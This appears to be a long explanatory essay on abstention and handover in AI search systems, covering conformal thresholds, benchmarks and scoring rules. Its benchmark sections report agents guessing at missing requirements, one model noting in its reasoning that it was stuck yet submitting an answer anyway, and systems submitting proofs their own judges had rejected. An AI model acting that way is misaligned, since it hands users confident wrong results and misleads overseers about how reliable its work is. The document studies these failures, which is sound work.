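Raising the limit from nine tries to a hundred adds about two percentage points of correct answers and 35 of wrong ones. A team that measures only overall accuracy will also miss how unreliable the last tries are. With a limit of 20, 71% of all answers are correct, but an answer accepted on the twentieth try is almost always wrong.

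Real tasks don't divide neatly into solvable and unsolvable, so the decline is usually more gradual than this. It can also start lower. When experts rechecked two-attempt solutions for Rao and colleagues, too few were sound to meet a bar of 80%. Rao and colleagues applied the lesson to training data with a method that makes two attempts at a problem and, if both fail, uses the known answer to repair one of them. Models trained on the results did at least as well as models trained on the best of sixteen attempts, with about a fifth of the computation. A deployed system has no known answer to use for repairs, so it may have to call a person instead of making a third attempt.

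The same comparison can also end a single attempt early. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model stops reasoning partway through when the expected value of continuing, which has to be estimated, falls below the reward for abstaining.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

A system with a confidence score can answer when the score is above a threshold and abstain otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate. If higher-scored answers are more likely to be right, it also lowers the share of answers that are wrong, which researchers call the selective risk. Plotting selective risk against answer rate shows how many answers are lost for each reduction in errors. The results for different limits on tries in the last table form such a curve, from 11% wrong at a 15% answer rate to 49% wrong at a 93% answer rate.

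How often a system abstains can matter more than which model it uses. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their system split each claim into conditions, used a separate model to compare each condition with the evidence, and abstained if the evidence was too weak to support or contradict the claim. Without abstention, the six models differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding the least confident answers substantially reduced errors for all of them.

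Part of the drop in answer rate is unavoidable. Suppose a generator is wrong on 40% of tasks and the user wants at most 10% of the returned answers to be wrong. Even with a flawless detector of mistakes, the system can return only the correct answers, which cover 60% of tasks, plus enough wrong ones to make up 10% of the answers returned. That is 67% of tasks, so the system must abstain on at least a third. In general, the minimum abstention rate is (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the generator's error rate and α is the user's limit. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this bound to Kotte. Real detectors are far from flawless, so systems that use them have to abstain more.

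### What conformal methods promise

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold that is guaranteed to keep the error rate below a stated limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the confidence score being accurate or following any particular distribution. Picking a threshold because it looked good on past data gives no such guarantee.

1. Run the complete system on a set of tasks, and record its confidence score for each answer and whether the answer was correct.
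2. Start with a strict threshold. Count the tasks that it would answer and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably consistent with those counts, at 95% confidence, say.
4. Loosen the threshold step by step for as long as this upper value stays below the limit, then keep the last threshold that passed.
5. If no threshold passes, abstain on everything.

Using the upper value accounts for luck. With a limit of 10%, four errors in a hundred answers are acceptable but five are not, even though the observed rate is only 5%. Even with no errors, supporting a limit of 10% requires 29 answered cases.

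The guarantee applies to the average over many tasks, so it does not certify any particular answer. Some methods limit the share of *answers* that are wrong, while others limit the share of all *tasks* that get a wrong answer and count an abstention as no error. A system that answers only one task in five can meet a 10% limit of the second kind even if half of its answers are wrong. Anyone relying on the answers should therefore ask for the first kind.

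### What breaks the promise

The labels used to set the threshold may be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this on a search-based system that turns questions into database queries. It wrote fifty queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result and answered with one from the largest group. Its confidence was the share of queries in that group. The usual test labels a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on the benchmark's database, but two queries that mean different things can return the same result by chance. Liu and colleagues used these labels to set a confidence threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. Two database experts then judged the answers without seeing the labels. By their judgement, the system answered 20.0% of all questions wrongly with one model and 17.2% with another.

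Stricter labels didn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues compared results on several databases per question, the measured error rate rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points. But the experts judged that only a little over a third of the answers that failed this stricter comparison were wrong, and that 15–18% of those that passed were wrong too. One cause was that an estimated 17.5% of the benchmark's questions had a faulty reference query.

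A threshold is calibrated for the system that produced the labelled cases, including its search budget, so it may not hold if the generator changes. A new model's mistakes may get higher scores, as the larger Llama model's did, and the calibration does not protect against this. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies conformal methods to translating instructions into formal logic, notes that these methods provide neither a good confidence score nor robustness to a shift in the data.

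The mix of tasks may also change. Suppose that, at a given threshold, 2% of the answers to easy tasks are wrong and 18% of the answers to hard ones are. With equal numbers of each, the error rate is 10%. If 80% of the answers are to hard tasks, it rises to nearly 15%, even with the same model and threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, changed the mix of question groups in their tests and found that a standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set a separate threshold for each group. On a set of school science questions, this kept two small models within the limit in all 500 trials but lowered the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points.

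A subtler failure comes from checking only the answers the system gives. These checks can reveal that the current threshold is too loose, but not that a looser one would be safe, because nobody checks the withheld answers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a controller that stays within its limit in this situation but gets stuck at its current threshold. The remedy is to check a random sample of all tasks, including those the system didn't answer. If only one task in ten is checked, certifying a looser threshold takes up to ten times as long as it would if every task were checked.

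*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that adjusts the threshold as tasks arrive, using limited user feedback. If a user marks an answer with a score of 0.8 as wrong, the method updates every threshold below 0.8, since each would have let that answer through. It works even if the tasks change in an unfavourable way. The amount by which errors can exceed the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks reduce it to a tenth. The method only works if the user can recognise a wrong answer, because approving a plausible but faulty proof teaches the system to accept more of them.

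Without labels, a system can still measure how well its own samples agree, and several stopping rules use this measure. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that stops once it has established, with a controlled risk of error, which answer the model gives most often. The paper states that this guarantee is distinct from correctness. *BARS* (2026) returns no answer if the samples run out before the leading answer is clear, while a similar rule returns the current leader anyway.

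Certifying even the most common answer takes many samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that its certified stopping rule, at a 5% error level, needs at least 53 samples even if they all give the same answer. With a budget of 20 samples per question, the rule never stops a search early.

### What it costs to measure a search

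To set a limit on tries, a team will usually look at a sampling curve, which plots the accuracy of the selected answer against the number of answers sampled. For a benchmark of 100 questions and up to 64 samples each, an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve requires only 6,400 generated answers.

Choosing a limit from the curve is harder to justify, because the team picks the best-looking of 64 points and some points look good by luck. Margins of error that hold for each point separately don't account for this, so the team needs a band that contains the whole curve at once. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates that, with a standard fixed design, a band accurate to about three percentage points either way at 95% confidence requires 192,000 generated answers, thirty times as many as drawing the curve requires.

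Much of that sampling goes toward reducing uncertainty that doesn't matter. With 64 samples per question, about three-quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions. If the benchmark is a fixed list, the audit can remove this variation by including every question in each round. Sarkar and Baichoo's paired audit runs two fresh searches on each question and uses the differences between them to estimate the remaining noise. On a new set of answers to 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, it certified the curve with 79,133 answers.

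Labelling is a smaller part of the work. The selected answer changes only when a new sample beats every earlier score, which happens fewer than five times on average in a run of 64, so only those samples need grading. If people do the grading, this still requires thousands of expert judgements for one generator, one verifier and one list of questions. The resulting curve also shows only average accuracy at each limit, so it would not reveal that the answers accepted last are the bad ones.

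### How much a few abstentions can buy

Allowing occasional abstention can greatly reduce errors when the errors are concentrated in a few close calls. Huang, Hou and Tan (2026) prove this for a classic problem in statistics in *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*. A learner has several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. It can divide T noisy measurements among the arms as it likes, and then it must name the best one. For example, a team might time several versions of a program on a noisy computer to find the fastest.

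If the learner must always name an arm, its chance of error after T measurements, averaged over many such problems, falls no faster than 1/√T, so taking four times as many measurements at best halves it. If the learner may abstain on a small share α of the problems, its chance of naming a wrong arm falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−α²T/8κ²), where κ measures how common near-ties between the two best arms are. At that rate, four times as many measurements would cut an error rate of one in a hundred to one in a hundred million.

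The formula follows from three steps:

1. The two best arms differ by less than a small gap g in about a share κg of problems.
2. A learner that may abstain on a share α can therefore skip every problem with a gap below α/κ.
3. With two arms measured equally often, the chance of confusing them falls as e^(−g²T/8). Putting in the smallest remaining gap, α/κ, gives the result.

A learner that can't abstain has to guess on the near-ties, and those guesses dominate its error rate however many measurements it makes.

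Abstention can also reduce the number of measurements needed. In a companion paper, *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026), the same three mathematicians fix the permitted error rate and ask how many measurements the learner needs on average. For an error rate of 0.1%, their formula implies that allowing abstention on 5% of problems cuts that number to about a tenth, up to constant factors. They give the example of drug screening, where a laboratory can send two compounds that perform almost equally well for further tests instead of first determining which is better.

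The exponential gain appears only when T, the number of measurements, is well above 8κ²/α². For α = 5% and κ = 1, that means well above 3,200 measurements. The gain is also an average over many problems drawn from a known distribution. On a single problem with a clear winner, errors already fall exponentially without abstention, and abstaining adds little.

For AI search, the more serious restriction is that the measurements can be noisy but must be unbiased. Timing a program repeatedly brings the average closer to its true speed, but asking a fooled AI judge again doesn't correct its error, and its scores may show a wide gap between candidates when it is confidently wrong. So the result supports a small abstention budget for choosing between candidates that a system can measure without bias, but not when the verifier consistently misjudges some of them.

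### When nobody can estimate the probability

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is correct, and for many tasks nobody knows it. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the decision depends only on which side of the bar the probability lies. If the bar is 80%, it makes no difference whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the difficulty for some tasks when it says that the optimal rule requires exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice.

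A rough idea of how likely an answer is to be correct is therefore often enough to decide whether to return it. A machine-checked proof of a statement that experts have settled in advance is reliable enough for almost any standard. An AI checker's approval of a solution to an open research problem falls short of most standards, judging by Aletheia, where under one-third of the approved solutions were correct.

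The hard case is a task with no trustworthy verifier and no comparable past cases, such as an AI's proposed cause for a patient's unusual combination of symptoms. A confidence score doesn't help, because a score of 0.95 means "right 95% of the time" only if somebody has checked many similar answers with that score, and no such checks exist here. The spread of the model's own answers can't replace those checks either, as the title of *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) indicates.

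That leaves the type of task and the stakes. One workable method is to agree on a range for P that informed people would defend, and check whether the bar falls outside it. Suppose they can say only that the answer is between 30% and 95% likely to be correct, with b = 1 and h = 0. If the harm from a wrong answer is less than 0.4, the bar is below 30% and the system should answer. This would fit a list of possible product names, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds. If the harm is more than 19, as it might be for a treatment that can't be undone, the bar is above 95% and the system should hand the task over, whatever its score. Between those values, the evidence isn't enough to decide, and whoever is responsible for the harm has to set a policy before the search runs. If they wait until an answer has arrived, they may be tempted to choose the policy that lets a persuasive answer through.

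A separate component can apply that policy by recognising the type of task. *Removable Defects* argues that the decision to escalate shouldn't rest on the acting system's own confidence, and that detecting an out-of-scope task can take much less work than solving it. In its model, each tenfold reduction in missed cases requires only a fixed amount of additional evidence. This assumes that out-of-scope tasks differ from the others in some observable way. A request for a drug dose is easy to recognise, but a mathematics question beyond the generator's ability can look ordinary, and repeated failures may be the only sign that it is out of scope.

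### Does the rule abstain too much?

The obvious objection is that a system built this way will hardly ever answer. In the late-acceptance example, with a bar of 90%, the system returns nothing on every task, although 89% of its first-try answers would have been right. Salem and colleagues' stricter thresholds had a similar effect on MMLU-Pro, where one model abstained on every question. A system that always abstains never makes a mistake, but nobody would pay for it, and people might switch to one that answers everything.

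Some abstentions come from the guarantee rather than Chow's rule. Suppose a team has twenty labelled cases above some threshold and all twenty are correct. The best estimate of the error rate is very low, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 14%, so a conformal method with a limit of 10% rejects the threshold. Nine more correct cases would make it pass. When a system abstains because it has too few labels, the remedy is to collect more rather than relax the requirement.

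The rest depends on how bad the team considers a wrong answer and a handover to be, and the team can revise both judgments. At 89% correct and c = 9, each answer loses about 0.12 of a correct answer's value on average, so returning nothing is better. At c = 7, the bar is 87.5% and a single try is worth making. If the system seems too cautious, either a wrong answer does less harm than the team assumed or handing over is worse than it assumed, perhaps because the reviewers have a backlog. Either is a good reason to lower the bar. Wanting a higher answer rate isn't a good reason, because it doesn't change the chance that an answer is wrong or the harm a wrong answer does.

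## Do current AI systems stop when they should?

Current AI systems usually don't stop when they should unless somebody has built or trained them to. In tests from 2026, coding agents mostly guessed at missing requirements when they could have asked, and models with a lookup tool tried to answer questions that have no answer. Systems with an extra filter or a tuned threshold did better, but still let some wrong answers through.

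### Asking for missing information

HiL-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI agents ask a human for help when a request is unclear. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 150 coding tasks and 150 database questions that strong models could usually solve, and put three to five flaws, called blockers, into each. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary fact is missing. For example, one question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, and the other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

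The agent can ask questions at any point. The "human" who replies is a language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a blocker, it gives the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Guessing rarely works, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking.

Checking a request for gaps before starting work would miss most of them, because they become visible only once the work has started. In the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written question.

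An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, so the score also penalises useless questions. Recall (R) is the share of blockers that the agent resolves, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that target a blocker. The combined score, Ask-F1, is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks fifty questions, only four of them about a blocker, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the plain average of the two is 44%.

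The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, and what share of the blockers each model resolved:

| Model | Database, nothing missing | Database, had to ask | Blockers resolved | Coding, nothing missing | Coding, had to ask | Blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
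| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Across both kinds of task combined, success fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the agents had to decide whether to ask. Part of that fall comes from the all-or-nothing design, since an agent with an 80% chance of noticing each of four blockers would notice all four only 41% of the time. But these agents did much worse than that, and on the coding tasks none resolved even two-fifths of the blockers.

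The four models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and worked confidently from a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues class as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better detection of uncertainty wouldn't have prevented those failures. All four models date from early 2026 and have successors, which may score higher.

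### Teaching a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that identified a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point based on the share of blockers it had found. Ignoring that final reward, asking a question raised the model's expected score if the question had more than a 25% chance of identifying a blocker.

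After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and solved more of 30 tasks that it hadn't seen. Training on database questions also helped with coding tasks, and training on coding tasks helped with database questions. This suggests that the model learned something more general than which details database questions tend to leave out.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model would proceed without asking when nothing is missing, because every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers. A model that had learned to assume something is always missing would score well here but annoy users with unnecessary questions. Including some complete requests would test for this. The simulated human also makes asking look easier than it is, since it always knows the answer and replies at once.

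### Looking things up can weaken abstention

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search tool helps models recognise unanswerable questions. "Search" here means looking up documents rather than generating candidates. Half of their 1,188 questions were unanswerable, and the other half were similar questions with known answers. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others left out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", without saying which Georgia).

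Nine models answered a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. On average, the tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered how often the models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by a little under 4 percentage points on average, and one improved slightly.

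The results with live web search are more convincing. All six models tested with it correctly abstained less often than without any search, by about six points on average, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 72%. The answers were graded by an AI judge that matched human labels 84% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but a drop in all six is less likely to be noise.

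Allowing more searches worsened the tradeoff between accuracy and abstention. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit for o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, from zero to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct abstentions kept falling. This is probably because a search nearly always returns something related to the question, which the model can turn into an answer. Models abstained more often when the retrieved text contained evidence against an answer.

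Even without a search tool, these models failed to abstain on nearly half of the unanswerable questions, so removing the tool would solve only a small part of the problem. They did worst on questions that left out necessary information, correctly abstaining 28% of the time without search and 22% with it. As in HiL-Bench, the right response to many of these questions was to ask the user a short question.

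### When the right answer isn't on the list

When all the candidates in a search are wrong, choosing among them is like taking a multiple-choice test with the correct option missing. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) gave this kind of test to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Each of the 100 problems asked a simple arithmetic question, such as 674 + 27 − 60, and offered three numbers and "None" as options.

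Jev picked the correct number 99% of the time when it was on the list, but picked "None" only 7% of the time when a wrong number replaced it. For example, the sum above comes to 641, but Jev chose 639 from a list of 642, 639 and 644.

Jev could check the numbers, though. When Zhong and colleagues had it judge each one separately as true or false, it rejected all three wrong numbers in 99% of the problems. It also rejected every wrong list when they gave it the result of the sum. Whether Jev rejected a list depended on the format of the choice and on how close the wrong numbers were to the correct answer. In one set of stock-counting problems, it rejected the list 20% of the time when the wrong numbers were off by 1 to 5, and 88% of the time when they were off by about 200.

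The fix changes the order of the decision. Normally the option with the highest probability wins, so "None" has to beat every number. Zhong and colleagues first compared the probability of "None" with a threshold, and looked at the numbers only if it fell below. Suppose that "None" gets 30% and the three numbers get 40%, 20% and 10%. The usual rule returns the first number, while a threshold of 25% rejects the list. (These figures are invented.)

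With a threshold chosen on separate problems, Jev correctly rejected 79% of the lists that lacked the right answer, up from 7%, and still picked the right number from 97% of the lists that contained it. If half of all lists lack the right answer, the threshold raises the share of returned answers that are correct from about one-half to just over 80%. The gain is much smaller if the right answer is rarely missing.

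This is a weakness of one model on one kind of task. Jev made no mistakes on lists about refund policies or logical eligibility, whether or not they included the right option. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model that reasons before answering, made no mistakes on the same arithmetic lists. Still, anyone who tested Jev only on lists that contained the answer would have found its 99% reassuring. A team can run the missing-option test on its own selector by deleting the correct candidates from cases it has already labelled.

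### Six solutions and four blanks

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that returned many wrong solutions to Erdős problems, did much better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on different base models. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. The experts consulted unanimously accepted the better of the two solutions for five of the six problems, and five out of seven experts accepted it for the other.

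According to the news site The Sociable, the First Proof team found that other AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct.

Several filters stood between Aletheia's drafts and the final result.

1. Inside Aletheia, a verifier marks each draft as complete, in need of fixes or critically flawed, as *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes. If no draft passes, the agent can return "No solution found".
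2. A separate call to Gemini 3 Deep Think then reviews the solution line by line and labels it correct, fixable or wrong. This step discarded one version's solution to Problem 3 and revised the other version's solutions to Problems 5 and 7.
3. Feng and colleagues chose the better of the two versions' solutions to each problem, using their own mathematical expertise.

The last step matters a lot, because one version had only four acceptable solutions out of six and the other had five. Of the three failures, one was based on a misreading of the question, one lacked necessary detail, and one had a critical flaw even though the automatic review had already revised it. Someone who ran a single version and trusted its output would have had one or two wrong proofs among the six. That is far better than in the Erdős sweep, but the problems and the models were different.

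Six solutions are also too few to establish a low error rate. A system whose answers are right only 61% of the time would get all six right about one time in twenty.

The four blanks are harder to assess. For some, Aletheia explicitly reported no solution. For others, it ran out of time, which doesn't mean it had judged every candidate bad. Apart from the discarded solution to Problem 3, there was no finished answer to grade, so nobody knows how often Aletheia withheld a correct answer. To find out, a team would have to save the best rejected drafts and have experts grade those too.

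### Tests that reward guessing

Feng and colleagues built Aletheia to leave blanks because they think many mathematicians would give up some solved problems for fewer wrong proofs. Most benchmarks give developers the opposite incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper that proposed writing a confidence target into the task, argues that models guess partly because the usual grading rewards it. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, guessing can never lower the score, and even an answer with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average. For this reason, NVIDIA's Olympiad system submitted proofs that its own judges had not accepted.

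First Proof's later rounds show how the rules affect whether systems stop. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, held in June 2026, which required ten solutions from each of four systems. OpenAI's prompt told its model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The four systems produced 39 of the 40 solutions, and a technical fault accounts for the missing one. All four submitted a proof for a metric geometry problem on which none had made substantial progress.

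First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for its third round, in October, so that a blank would score higher than a wrong answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five of the ten problems in that round blank and got three right. The results chart on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page marks unsubmitted problems only for Siege. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted answers to all ten and got seven right.

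Siege was right on 60% of the problems it answered and GPT-6 Astra on 70%, although only Siege abstained. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, GPT-6 Astra gets 4 points and Siege gets 1. Siege would score higher only if a wrong answer lost more than four points. The two use different base models, so this comparison isn't a fair test of abstaining, but it does show that a system can leave many problems unanswered without its remaining answers being especially reliable.

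The size of the penalty matters too. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), an analysis of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, includes one that deducts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer, where N is the number of options. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. The threshold under the rule for when to answer is then 25%. A model that is 40% sure should still answer, so this penalty discourages only answers that are no better than chance.

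*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, reports correct answers, declined answers and confident errors separately instead of choosing a penalty for wrong answers. It does so on the grounds that a human can take over when a model declines, but not when it makes a confident error. Its main measure is still accuracy, which rewards guessing. But a hospital can weight the three counts itself, and a model that guesses more will have a higher count of confident errors.

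Grading incentives can't be the whole explanation. In HiL-Bench, guessing almost never worked and asking questions didn't count against the pass rate, yet the agents still guessed. Training incentives could explain this if the agents had learned to guess on tasks where guessing was rewarded. In that case, adding a penalty to the final evaluation won't change a model's habits unless developers also use one in training, as Trinh and colleagues did.

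A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the grader detects them. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and abstaining earns zero. If the tests pass every correct answer but also pass 20% of wrong ones, a wrong answer loses only 0.6 points on average. Guessing then scores better than abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right is above 37.5%, rather than 50%. A model trained with such tests would learn to answer too often.

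### Handing over partway through an answer

A system can also hand over a task before it has finished an answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success while it writes, and passes the task to a larger model if the estimate falls too low.

The estimate starts at the small model's usual success rate. After each step, the system measures a signal, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word, and multiplies the odds of success by how common that signal is in successful attempts relative to failed ones. If the odds start at 1 to 1, three signals that are each twice as common in failures reduce them to 1 to 8, or about an 11% chance of success. The ratios have to come from earlier attempts that somebody has labelled as right or wrong, because a model can give its next word a high probability and still be wrong.

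Let s be the small model's current chance of success and q the larger model's. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, g the cost of handing over and r the cost of the computation needed to finish.

1. Finishing costs r + (1 − s)L on average.
2. Handing over costs g + (1 − q)L.
3. Handing over is cheaper when s < q − g/L + r/L.

With q = 90%, L = 100, g = 10 and r = 5, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 85%. The threshold falls to 80% by the end of the answer, when r is zero. This rule hands over slightly too readily because it doesn't account for the chance that the next few steps will make clear whether to hand over. Shaikh proves that the best policy still uses a threshold at each step, which can be calculated by working backwards from the end.

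Handing over at the right time depends on whether the estimate is calibrated, meaning that attempts with an estimate of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Suppose the small model has finished its answer with an estimate of 95%, but the true chance of success is 50%. It keeps the task at an expected loss of 50, when handing over would have meant a loss of 20. Shaikh proves that the calibration error puts an upper limit on this extra loss, and concludes that improving the estimates helps more than using a cleverer decision rule.

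In a first test, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters handed tasks to one with 7 billion. Two of Shaikh's three advance predictions held. With the same resources, handing over partway through an answer worked better than waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over, and the estimate became better at separating successes from failures as the answer went on. The test used a fixed threshold, although the theory recommends a changing one.

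Shaikh's basic model also assumes that the larger model does equally well regardless of the small model's signals. In practice, tasks that the small model fails are often hard for the larger one too, and perhaps for a person. If q is only 50% on the tasks that trigger a handover, the final threshold in the example drops from 80% to 40%. A system that still used 80% would make many handovers that weren't worthwhile.

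## What should a "nothing selected" result contain, and where should it go?

A "nothing selected" result should give the reason the system selected no candidate, the evidence it gathered and the decision it needs. It should go to a named person with the authority to stop the action, along with a deadline and a safe default in case that person doesn't reply.

Developers have to design a "nothing selected" result, because software that calls a search is usually written to handle only an answer or an error message. An error means that something broke, whereas selecting nothing can be the correct result of a search that worked. A program that treats this result as an error will probably run the search again, which on a hard task mostly adds wrong answers. Treating it as an empty answer can be worse. Suppose a hospital system searches for interactions between a patient's drugs and selects nothing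 because its two sources contradict each other. If the screen shows "no interactions found", a doctor may prescribe a dangerous combination.

### Why the search selected nothing

The next step depends on the reason, as the coding agent with its fifty patches illustrates:

| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate passed | All fifty patches fail the tests | More search if the system has tried only a few candidates, otherwise an expert |
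| Candidates passed, but the checks aren't reliable enough or a decisive one couldn't run | Twelve patches pass a test suite that often accepts wrong ones | A better check |
| Verifiers disagree | A patch passes the tests, but an AI judge reports a security flaw | A check of the disputed point, then an expert |
| The specification is ambiguous | The bug report doesn't explain what an empty list should produce | A question to the user |
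| The budget ran out | Time ended with forty patches still untested | More search if time allows, otherwise the safe default |

More search becomes less worthwhile as candidates fail, because each failure makes it less likely that the generator can solve the task at all. If fifty patches fail on many different tests, the bug is probably hard, but if all fifty fail on the same test, somebody should check that test, since test suites sometimes reject correct programs.

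Verifiers can appear to disagree when one of them has failed to reach a conclusion. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a set of tools that checks mathematical claims with Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. One test claim was that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system checked the two readings separately. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB found the right value but couldn't prove that it was the maximum. Reporting this as "two tools against one" would have been misleading, because MATLAB produced no evidence against either result. The only open question was whether the author meant 0.37 as an exact or a rounded value.

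When several reasons apply, it makes sense to resolve the ambiguity first, since a better check or a longer search is wasted on the wrong reading. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives an agent that abstains three options: ask for exactly the missing information, run a limited check that commits no further resources, or hand over to a person if neither would resolve the problem.

Recording the reasons also shows a team what to fix. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for shared work between people and AI agents, attaches a category such as "insufficient evidence" or "policy conflict" to each abstention. A high abstention rate may reveal missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do. If most abstentions in a month come from ambiguous requests, for example, a better request form will help more than extra computing power.

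### Verdicts between pass and fail

A single score often doesn't show why the search stopped. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge scored 180 attempts at command-line tasks, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. A person who receives only a score of 0.51 can't tell whether a check failed or never ran.

Their own system, Agent-as-a-Verifier, gives each attempt a verdict based on separate checks:

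1. A model turns the task into a list of conditions that a correct result must meet. It doesn't see the candidate or the candidate's account of its work, so the candidate can't lower the standard.
2. Another model call looks for flaws in the list, such as a wrong result that would meet every condition or a correct one that would fail.
3. Further calls propose a check for each condition, run it and review the evidence.
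4. An ordinary program combines the results by fixed rules. No model can award a pass directly.

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every check passed with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every check passed, but some of the evidence depends on stated assumptions |
| Partial | Every required check that ran passed, but at least one couldn't run, or an advisory condition failed |
| Unverified | A check crashed, timed out or failed its review, or all the evidence came from the agent's own record |
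| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a required condition |

A missing or failed check never counts as a pass. The recipient can use the distinction between "partial" and "unverified" to decide what to do next. A crashed check may work on a second try, while one that can't run in the available environment needs a different tool or a person.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 tasks, each with five attempts, some of which had passed the benchmark and some of which had failed. It ranked a passing attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for scores from the same underlying model. The count includes ties for first place, which may favour a system with only a few verdicts. The method is also slow, taking tens of minutes to certify an attempt that takes about three minutes to produce.

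The six misses had three causes. On two tasks, the system verified a failing attempt because it had used the agent's own work as the reference. In one, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the checks compared its answer with the database it had repaired itself. On two others, the system read the task too literally and so refuted the only passing attempt. On the remaining two, the decisive checks couldn't run, so every attempt was unverified. The benchmark required a choice and counted these last two as misses, but a deployed system could have selected nothing and requested the missing check.

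A stronger model turned one of the false passes into an abstention. The agent had to find the document fifth most similar to a query, but it ranked the documents wrongly. The original verifier checked the answer against that same ranking and returned "verified". With the stronger model, the system reported only what the record and the delivered file could establish, and returned "partial" because one check was unavailable.

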